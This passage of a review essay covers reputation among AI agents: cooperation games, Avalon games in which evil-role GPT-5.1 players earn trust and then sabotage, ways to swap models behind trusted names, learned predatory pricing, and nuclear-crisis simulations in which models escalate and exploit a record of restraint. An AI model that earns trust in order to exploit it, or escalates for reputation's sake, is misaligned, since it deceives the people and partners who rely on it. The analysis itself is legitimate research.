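|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.10 | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
| Public goods game | 0.03 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.10 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| Trust game | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.43 |
| All four games | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.23 |

Records helped a good deal in the trust game but not in the traveller's dilemma. Letting the models agree on binding side payments worked better than either repetition or records, with an average of 0.80.

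Tewolde and colleagues prove that cooperation can be an equilibrium under all these arrangements if future rounds are likely enough, and their settings comfortably meet this requirement. But universal defection is also an equilibrium, so the theory does not determine which one the models will reach. The theory suggests that deeper records should help, since an observer needs to know whether a refusal to cooperate was justified, but in these experiments they hurt. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that the extra history, or the way the prompt presented it, confused the models.

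The models defected 80 to 100 per cent of the time against a partner that had defected in the previous round. They also cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one that had no history. Everyone has a blank record in the first round, so this difference may partly reflect a general decline in cooperation as play went on. Tewolde and colleagues had another model classify the reasons the players gave. With changing partners, uncertainty about the other players' intentions appeared in 58 per cent of decisions. Reciprocity did not appear in these decisions, though it sometimes did with fixed partners.

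### A shorter future with more cooperation

A lower chance of another round should make a reputation less valuable. In the prisoner's dilemma, the only game in which Tewolde and colleagues varied this chance, reputation often worked *better* when the future was shorter:

| Chance of another round | Fixed partners | Visible records | Deeper records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.86 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| 80% | 0.77 | 0.41 | 0.36 |
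| 90% | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.41 |

The trend is clear only for the simpler records. It conflicts with the gossip experiments, where cooperation generally rose as the prompt put more weight on the future.

The scoring may account for part of the difference between 0.54 and 0.32. Each game ran for a set number of rounds instead of ending at random, and each round was weighted by the chance that the game would have lasted that long. The first round therefore makes up about 30 per cent of the score when the chance of continuing is 70 per cent, and little more than 10 per cent when it is 90 per cent. If cooperation declines over the rounds, a lower chance of continuing gives a higher score even when the models behave the same way. But cooperation would have to collapse within the first few rounds for this to explain the whole difference. Each result also rests on only three repetitions, so chance may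 have contributed.

### Selection among models and among written strategies

Tewolde and colleagues also simulated what would happen if users kept switching to the models that earned the most. The six models began with equal shares of a population, and over 1,000 steps each model's share grew or shrank according to its payoff against the current mix. With fixed partners, the average payoff rose from 0.59 to 0.99. In the one-round games, it fell from 0.07 to 0.02 because selection removed the few models that still cooperated.

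This is an outer loop like population-based training, except that the models do not learn between rankings. The 0.99 shows which existing models would spread, but it does not show what a model would learn if its developer trained it on these payoffs. The simulation did not cover changing partners, where a model's payoff depends on the whole population and its records, not just on one pairing.

An earlier experiment did combine selection with reputation. In *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, Vallinder and Hughes (2024) had twelve copies of a model play twelve rounds of a donation game in which the recipient received twice what the donor gave up. Donors saw how the recipient had behaved before, and no two agents met more than once. Each agent wrote a strategy before the game. Afterwards, the six richest agents survived, and six new agents read the survivors' strategies before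 writing their own. This process ran for ten generations.

Selection here acted on the text that agents passed on, while their weights stayed the same. Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents earned the most, followed by Gemini 1.5 Flash and then GPT-4o. The Claude agents developed increasingly elaborate rules for punishing free riders, some of which depended on how a recipient's earlier partners had behaved. The GPT-4o agents became more distrustful over the generations. Results for the same model also varied between runs, depending partly on the strategies the agents happened to start with.

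The later papers criticize this design. Tewolde and colleagues note that each model met only copies of itself, so its success might not carry over to a mixed population. Zhu and colleagues object that cooperation is not an equilibrium in a game with a fixed number of rounds. This objection is weaker than it seems, because Vallinder and Hughes did not tell the agents the number of rounds, so the agents could not reason back from the last one. Newer models have replaced all three models tested, so the ranking is now mainly of historical interest.

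### Fifty linked games of Avalon

The agents in these games had little to remember about one another beyond a list of moves. Ellawela (2026) gave agents much richer memories in *Trust, Lies, and Long Memories*. Five copies of GPT-5.1, with fixed names, played 50 games of *The Resistance: Avalon*. In each game, three players are secretly good and two are evil. Players take turns proposing teams for missions, everyone votes, and an evil player on an approved team can sabotage the mission. After each game, the program revealed all the roles, and every agent wrote notes about the others to read in later games.

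The agents used these notes and referred to earlier games 105 times in their discussions. To measure reputation, Ellawela counted words such as "trustworthy" and "reliable" in the notes. By game 20, Alice had 76 such words and Diana 63, while Bob had 42 and Eve 29. In the remaining games, Alice and Diana together got 150 places on approved teams, 46 per cent more than the 103 that Bob and Eve got. The difference was 38 per cent when excluding the times players chose themselves.

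This is a correlation, and it is unclear what the reputations reflected. All five players were the same model, and the program drew new roles at random for every game. Other players called Bob "straightforward" in their notes 27 times after he had been good and never after he had been evil, so some of the praise probably just recorded who had recently drawn good roles, which does not help predict the next game. In game 35, Bob warned that relying on past games could be a trap. Other causes, such as a fixed speaking order, could also have favoured the same players throughout. Giving each player somebody else's notes at random would separate the effect of the notes from these causes.

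The study also didn't test whether agents behaved well to earn trust in later games. The nearest evidence comes from within single games, where evil players sometimes let early missions succeed, which set back their own side, and then used the trust this earned them to sabotage later ones. With the model at a medium or high reasoning setting, this happened in 9 of 12 games. At the low setting, it happened in none of the 6 games in the same set and in 27 of 76 other five-player games.

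### Whose reputation is it?

In all these experiments, each name stayed with the same model and basic instructions. In ordinary use, an operator can change the model or the instructions behind a name at any time. In *Dissociative Identity*, Hu, Rong and Van Kleek (2026) argue that language-model agents therefore lack the lasting identity that reputation depends on.

Reputation works, on their account, only if a record belongs to someone who lasts, whose past conduct predicts later conduct, who suffers from a bad name and who cannot cheaply get a new one. People roughly meet these conditions because each has one body. Hu and colleagues give four reasons why language-model agents do not:

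- An agent is an assembly of a model, a prompt, tools and memory, and an operator can replace any of these while keeping the name.
- Its character depends on training and instructions, so it can drift during a conversation or change completely with a new prompt.
- Its weights do not change with experience, and operators or attackers can edit or delete its notes.
- Anyone who runs an agent can copy it or replace it at almost no cost.

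An operator could therefore earn good ratings with one model and then put a cheaper one behind the same name, or abandon a name with bad ratings and start again. Someone else could study a trusted agent's answers, build an altered imitation and benefit from the resemblance. An agent could complete thousands of small, honest transactions within hours and then cheat in one large one. If partners know this, they have less reason to act on a good record, which lowers d for every agent, including the honest ones.

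Hu and colleagues go too far when they write that cooperation collapses if new names are free. They cite Friedman and Resnick, but in Friedman and Resnick's model, the dues imposed on newcomers preserve most of the benefit of cooperation.

Hu and colleagues also hold that punishment needs someone who feels it. But the incumbent in the chain-store game needs only a tendency to choose differently when it expects entrants to react, not feelings. The reasoning models in the gossip experiments had that tendency, since they donated when others would hear about a refusal and refused when nobody would. Deleting an agent's notes does not protect it from punishment, because its partners still have their own notes and can keep refusing to deal with it even if it does not know why.

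The swapping problem is harder to dismiss. Hu and colleagues point out that RepuNet, a reputation system for language-model agents, was tested with stable names and set-ups and no adversaries. CoopEval and the Avalon games had equally stable identities. The gossip experiments included adversaries, but these lied about other agents and did not change what was behind their own names.

### An owner who keeps the name

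The best reply is that the reputation can belong to whoever runs the agent. A restaurant can keep its good name when it changes chefs, because the owner who hires them gains or loses by what customers think. Likewise, an operator chooses the model, the prompt and the tools, and it loses future business if it puts a worse model behind a trusted name. In the investment condition, m can be close to 1 for the operator even if no model stays long enough to benefit.

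Hu and colleagues discuss a legal version of this idea, the "algorithmic corporation" proposed by Arbel, Goldstein and Salib in 2026. Humans would own the company and AI systems would run it, and it could hold property, sign contracts and go to court in its own name. Hu and colleagues welcome the proposal but object that it changes who is liable without making the agent itself accountable. That is true, but a customer mainly needs *someone* to have a reason to keep the agent honest. Hu and colleagues themselves say that companies have reputations because shareholders and executives bear the losses, and an agent's owner could bear them in the same way.

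A stronger objection is that the owner may be hard to find. Most services today have an identifiable operator, but when agents delegate to other agents through long chains, the person at the far end may understand little of what happens and control even less. Some agents may have no owner at all, such as abandoned programs still running or agents that pay for their own computing. A registry could help by giving names only to agents with a known owner, much like the intermediary that Friedman and Resnick proposed, and partners could refuse to deal with the rest. The registry could also require a deposit that the owner would lose after misconduct. Hu and colleagues accept that a large enough deposit could make fake identities unprofitable, but regard this as economic regulation rather than reputation.

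A registered owner can still change the model quietly, and customers may not notice until something goes wrong. Hu and colleagues suggest using cryptography to tie an agent's name to its exact set-up, so that any change triggers a new evaluation and clears its reputation. Deciding which changes should count is hard. An agent's memory changes after every encounter, so if every change cleared its reputation, the agent could never build one. If only a new model counted, the operator could still change the agent's conduct through its prompt without losing its reputation.

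Partners could keep records about models as well as names. Hu and colleagues cite a 2025 index of AI agents, most of which ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models. An agent's model may therefore predict its behaviour better than its own short record does, as the example of the five identical Avalon players suggests. If partners judged agents by their models, each operator would get only a small share of the benefit from its agent's good behaviour, but the model's developer would gain from all of it.

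An owner's or developer's reputation gives them a reason to choose models and write prompts that bring customers back. The model's weights come to reflect whether customers return only if someone trains the model on that outcome or keeps the versions that did best. The owner's choices then act as an outer loop, and which investments in reputation are selected depends on how long the owner waits before comparing results.

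## Reputation for toughness and the risk of escalation

An owner who keeps the agents that earn the most may end up with honest agents or with agents that rivals are afraid to provoke. The investment condition is the same whether partners treat an agent better out of trust or fear. Training that rewards a shop for the later benefits of a refund would also reward it for the later benefits of a price war.

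Unlike agents known for cooperating, which do well together, two agents known for never backing down will fight when they meet, like two drivers who both refuse to swerve in the game of chicken.

### When an opponent has reason to give way

A patient incumbent facing entrants who each play once can earn nearly as much as if it were bound to fight. Opponents who stay in the game are harder to influence. A player that fights every time can convince a long-lived opponent that the fighting will continue as long as the opponent behaves as it does now, but it can't show how it would respond if the opponent changed course. Wolitzky notes that an opponent may suspect its first concession will only bring worse treatment. An opponent that suspects this has no reason to concede, however many fights it has seen.

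Mailath and Samuelson give an example in which both players would earn 10 per round if player 2 always cooperated. Player 2 cooperates only every other round, which earns it 9.5 on average and leaves player 1 with as little as 1. Player 2 thinks there is a one-in-ten chance that player 1 will punish any change in this pattern forever. Changing would earn player 2 at most 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1, so it sticks to the pattern.

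A reputation for toughness avoids this difficulty in chicken, provided the tough player is much more patient than its opponent. If one driver always goes straight, the other does best by swerving. Swerving already gives it the lowest payoff the first driver can force on it, so the first driver can't punish it further for giving way. Wolitzky credits Klaus Schmidt with the general result, which also covers a long-lived entrant in the chain-store game. It can therefore be easier to make a long-lived opponent afraid than to win its trust. This advantage probably disappears when a concession weakens whoever makes it, as when a country gives up a fortified border and can then be pushed further.

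### Two players who both hold out

If both players are equally patient and each might be the stubborn type, they can't both get the payoff that commitment would earn. In the game of Bach or Stravinsky, for example, Wolitzky expects play to resemble a war of attrition, in which both hold out until one gives way and so reveals that it isn't the stubborn type.

A rough calculation shows how wasteful such a standoff can be. Each player gets 0 per round while both hold out. Once one gives way, it gets 1 per round from then on and its rival gets 2. With a discount factor of δ, waiting one more round is worthwhile only if the rival will give way with probability at least (1 − δ)/δ, which is about 1 per cent when δ = 0.99. If each player gives way at exactly this rate, the standoff lasts about 50 rounds on average, and neither player can expect to do noticeably better than if it had given way at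 once. When δ = 0.999, the standoff lasts about 500 rounds, so patience mainly prolongs the fight here, although it helps a player that is the only one building a reputation.

Reputation-building can fail even when the players want the same thing. In a game that Cripps and Thomas studied in 1997, both players get 1 if they both choose B, and otherwise both get 0. Each thinks there is a small chance that the other is committed to B. Even when both players are patient, the game has equilibria in which they earn almost nothing. Wolitzky explains that a more patient player will choose B more times to persuade its partner, but an equally patient partner also needs more persuading before it must respond. The problem goes away if one player is much more patient than the other, or if the players observe each other with enough random error.

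### Lapses that opponents cannot see

In other games, random error does harm because it lets a player neglect its reputation without being caught at once. Suppose a city wants drivers to believe that police always patrol a certain road. Patrols cost money whether or not anyone speeds, and drivers sometimes see a police car when patrols are light and sometimes miss one when they are heavy. Once drivers expect patrols, the city can save money by skipping a day, since one day without a police car hardly changes their belief. The city faces the same temptation every day, and over the years its lapses mean that drivers see police cars less often.

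Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson proved in 2004 that under such conditions an ordinary player's reputation eventually disappears with probability 1, in every equilibrium. This is compatible with the Fudenberg–Levine bound because the bound concerns a player's average payoff as seen from the start, which depends mostly on the first 1/(1 − δ) or so encounters. The reputation may collapse long after that. Mailath and Samuelson argue that the later period still matters, because an observer often starts watching a relationship midway and doesn't know how old it is.

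The theorem requires that the player would gain by lapsing once its opponents give way. This is true of patrols but not of chicken, where going straight is already the best reply to a driver who swerves. It isn't true of the chain-store game either, because an incumbent saves nothing by becoming soft if nobody enters. Reputations that cost something to keep up every day are the ones that wear away like this. (A fighting reputation can still erode for other reasons, such as the outside news in Dilmé and Kolb's model.)

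Wolitzky describes two ways reputations can persist. Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson showed in 2012 that a small constant chance of the player being replaced can sustain a reputation, because opponents can never be sure they face an ordinary player. In a 2014 model by Liu and Skrzypacz, opponents remember only a limited number of past periods, so the player repeatedly rebuilds trust and exploits it as soon as its visible record is clean. Language-model agents could plausibly face both situations, since operators can replace the model behind a name and agents often see only a partner's last few moves.

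### Misread commitments

In Kreps and Wilson's model, the tough incumbent is tough by nature. Adolph and Wolfstetter's *Reputation and Imperfectly Observable Commitment* (1996) examines an incumbent that has to choose to be tough. There is a small chance that it can bind itself in advance to a plan for every town, for example by giving its managers a contract that rewards fighting. Entrants see every fight correctly but have a slight chance of misreading the plan. As a result, every entrant enters and the incumbent never fights, as in Selten's original argument.

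The proof relies on entrants correctly anticipating, in equilibrium, which plan a bound incumbent will choose. They ignore any report of a different plan because it could be a misreading, so the incumbent can't influence them by changing its plan.

If the plan includes any fights, there is a last town where it calls for one. Later entrants will come in anyway, so the threat to fight there is useful only if it deters that town's entrant. But an unbound incumbent would have copied the plan up to that point, so this entrant has learned nothing from earlier towns, and its initial suspicion is too weak to deter it. It enters, and the incumbent takes a loss by fighting and gains nothing, so it would have done better to drop that fight from the plan. Therefore, no plan with fights can be part of an equilibrium.

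Adolph and Wolfstetter excluded plans that involve chance, and they note that in a related game such plans can restore the value of commitment. Their argument also depends on entrants being certain what a bound incumbent would choose. Entrants that had learned from many incumbents with different plans would find even an imperfect report informative, so it might still deter them.

### Stubborn learners and adaptable ones

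These theorems suggest an analogy to learning agents, though none of them is about learning algorithms. A shaper resembles the patient incumbent because its objective spans many episodes, and its naive partner resembles the series of short-lived entrants. Two shapers resemble two equally patient reputation-builders.

Learning speed could have a similar effect. If one agent's policy hardly changes while its partner's changes quickly, the partner will adapt to it as if it were committed. But a slow naive learner has not learned to invest in toughness, because its return excludes any gains from concessions in later episodes. If toughness lowers its current return, its updates will gradually remove the toughness.

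The results in chicken that Lu and colleagues report, with 1 at stake when one driver gives way and 100 lost in a crash, fit this analogy in part:

| Learner | Average score against a naive learner | Average score against its own kind |
|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| LOLA | 0.94 | −85.96 |
| M-FOS | 0.97 | −0.01 |

Against a naive learner, M-FOS got a payoff of nearly 1, which is what a binding commitment to go straight would earn. Two LOLA agents crashed in about 86 per cent of rounds, while two M-FOS agents crashed in about one in ten thousand. Long horizons therefore do not always lead to a war of attrition. The M-FOS agents had trained against each other and could see each other's exact policies, which removes much of the uncertainty that keeps both sides holding out.

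Other experiments show a similar pattern. In *Learning in two-player games between transparent opponents* (2020), small differences in starting parameters determined which of two naive learners gave way in the game of chicken. When both learners took account of the other's learning, the one that assumed a higher learning rate for its opponent mostly defected, yet got that opponent to cooperate almost always. In *Noncooperative Human-AI Agent Dynamics* (2026), a forceful type of simulated player had a significant advantage over learners that adapted to it, but two players of this type ended up in permanent conflict. In *Opponent Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2019), an agent that modelled its opponent's reasoning beat an adaptive learner but clashed with a shaping one.

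This also happens in games other than Chicken. *Stable Opponent Shaping in Differentiable Games* (2018) analyses a game based on a tandem bicycle, in which two LOLA agents each push ahead, predicting that the other will adjust. Both end up worse off, whatever their learning rate.

These experiments show that an agent can benefit from being stubborn against learners that adapt. But as with the shaped partners in the prisoner's dilemma, a learner that swerved might also have swerved for an opponent it had never met.

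### Pecking orders among named agents

In one experiment, agents could identify their opponents and learn which ones to yield to. Rachum, Nakar and colleagues (2024), in *Emergent Dominance Hierarchies in Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained 300 populations of six agents, and each agent had its own neural network. In every episode, the program paired agents at random for a single round of chicken, and each agent saw only its opponent's identity. If one agent was aggressive and the other yielded, the aggressive agent got 5 and the other got −2. Each got 0 if both yielded and −10 if both were aggressive.

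With these payoffs, aggression is worthwhile against an opponent that is aggressive less than 5/13 of the time, or about 38 per cent. Once one member of a pair becomes a little more aggressive, the other learns to yield, which makes aggression even more rewarding. The pairs settled into stable relationships of this kind, which together formed a hierarchy. Which agents ended up on top was largely arbitrary. The 300 populations produced 248 different hierarchies, only 17 of which contained a cycle, such as A dominating B, B dominating C and C dominating A.

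Rachum and colleagues then varied the share of identity signals that were random, in steps from none to all, with ten populations at each step. The less accurately agents could identify their opponents, the weaker the dominance relationships became.

Recognition probably reduced fighting in this game. Without it, the payoffs allow a stable outcome in which two agents are always aggressive and four always yield. The two aggressive agents clash whenever they meet, and the average reward is about 0.13 per encounter. If every pair knows which agent will yield, nobody clashes and the average is 1.5.

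These agents had reputations, because each agent's weights stored an expectation of how a particular opponent would behave, and that expectation survived every episode reset. But the agents did not build their reputations as investments. Each episode lasted one round, so an agent's return did not include the later effects of its aggression. Agents also did not see fights between others, so beating one opponent could not deter the rest.

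A further test suggests that a new agent can inherit the rank attached to its name. The researchers kept two agents from a settled population and replaced the other four with untrained agents that took over their names. Among the newcomers, a median of 80 per cent of dominance relationships matched the original order, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance. The experienced agents yielded to some names and were aggressive towards others. A newcomer with a feared name would therefore learn that aggression worked against both experienced agents, and it probably then tried it on the other newcomers.

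In preliminary runs by Rachum and colleagues with a higher learning rate, hierarchies were unstable and agents changed rank. They did not vary the horizon or give agents in the same population different learning rates, the latter of which would have tested whether slow learners rise to the top. They suggest adding opponent shaping, which might lead an agent to act now so that others later rank it higher.

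### Predatory pricing without a reputation

A firm can also gain by fighting if it drives a rival out of business. *Algorithmic Predation* (Pieroth, Petersen and Bichler, 2025) trained three firms to set prices over four rounds. A firm that charged less than average gained customers for the next round, and one that lost too many had to leave the market. Two firms had unit costs of 0.8, while the third's ranged from 0.42 to 0.95. The researchers did 1,200 training runs with two policy-gradient algorithms.

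When the third firm had a large enough cost advantage, it learned predatory pricing. With a cost of 0.51, for instance, it priced close to cost until one rival left, which happened by the third round. The two remaining firms then raised their prices. When the third firm's costs were high, its rivals drove it out.

The price war trades an early loss for a later gain, and ordinary training rewards it because both fall within the same episode. But it does not depend on reputation. In half of the runs, firms saw only the round number, so they could not react to rivals' actions, yet the outcomes were nearly the same as when they saw everyone's demand. Reputation would matter if news of the price war kept new firms out of another market, but the experiment had no other market and no new firms.

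No published experiment appears to have trained learners on the chain-store game, or on bargaining against possibly stubborn opponents, while varying what carries over between episodes. The evidence on learned toughness therefore comes from games that each leave out part of the problem.

### Credibility in simulated nuclear crises

Language models have played games in which they explicitly judged whether to believe each other's threats. In Payne's (2026) *AI Arms and Influence*, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed states in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each turn, both models assessed the opponent's credibility, predicted its next move, announced an intention and chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 possible actions ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. The models' record of earlier turns faded over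 time, except for major betrayals. The program also occasionally replaced an action with a more aggressive one, and only the player whose action it changed knew it was an accident.

Opponents seldom backed down when threatened, de-escalating after 25 per cent of 268 nuclear-level actions. This rate does not measure the effect of a threat, which depends on how often opponents would have de-escalated without one. The threats that preceded de-escalation came mainly from players that had already carried out earlier threats. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession.

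GPT-5.2 gained a reputation for restraint. In games without a deadline, it usually announced mild actions and then took them. Its opponents believed it and escalated, and it lost all four of these games against other models. With a deadline, it won six of eight games. In one such game, it held back for 18 turns, and Gemini then predicted a conventional attack, citing GPT-5.2's record of doing less than it threatened. On turn 19, GPT-5.2 chose a large nuclear campaign, which a random accident turned into all-out war.

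This late attack looks like the exploitation of goodwill at the end of a trial, but it could also be a simple response to the threat of defeat. The deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so Payne could not fully separate the effect of a shorter horizon from that of a different scenario.

Payne also describes a "credibility trap", in which players that believe each other's threats escalate faster. The evidence is one game between two copies of each model:

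| Players | Credibility of both sides | First nuclear-level action | Length of game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two copies of Claude | High | Turn 4 | 7 turns |
| Two copies of GPT-5.2 | High | Turn 6 | 40 turns |
| Two copies of Gemini | Low | Turn 1 | 9 turns |

This is weak support, because the two copies of GPT-5.2 were also highly credible, yet they played the longest game and neither went beyond nuclear signalling. The copies of Gemini, which had little credibility, reached the nuclear level first. What others believe a player is committed to seems to matter more than how firmly they believe it.

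The models often gave reputation as a reason to escalate. In the game between two copies of Claude, one wrote that if it backed down, "every rival worldwide will see that sustained pressure can defeat my resolve", and then chose a large nuclear campaign. The game had no other rivals. The scenarios encouraged such reasoning, and some warned that backing down could cause allies to defect. One of the two leaders was also described as unpredictable, which probably contributed to Gemini's talk of using unpredictability as a tool. As in the experiments by Jung and colleagues, the models may have been responding to a future that the prompt described but that would never happen.

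The language a game is played in may also matter. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) notes that Payne ran every game in English and raises the question of whether associations specific to another language could strengthen restraint. Models have also escalated in simulations with more than two players. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) summarises an earlier set of simulations in which eight model-run countries interacted over 14 simulated days. All five models tested were prone to sudden escalation, and none de-escalated over the course of a simulation.

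Payne did not vary whether memories carried over from one game to the next or whether players could recognise a previous opponent. Payne also did not train the models on the results. The games therefore show how these models reason about credibility when a prompt puts them in a crisis, but not whether training on repeated crises would teach a model to start fights for the sake of its reputation.
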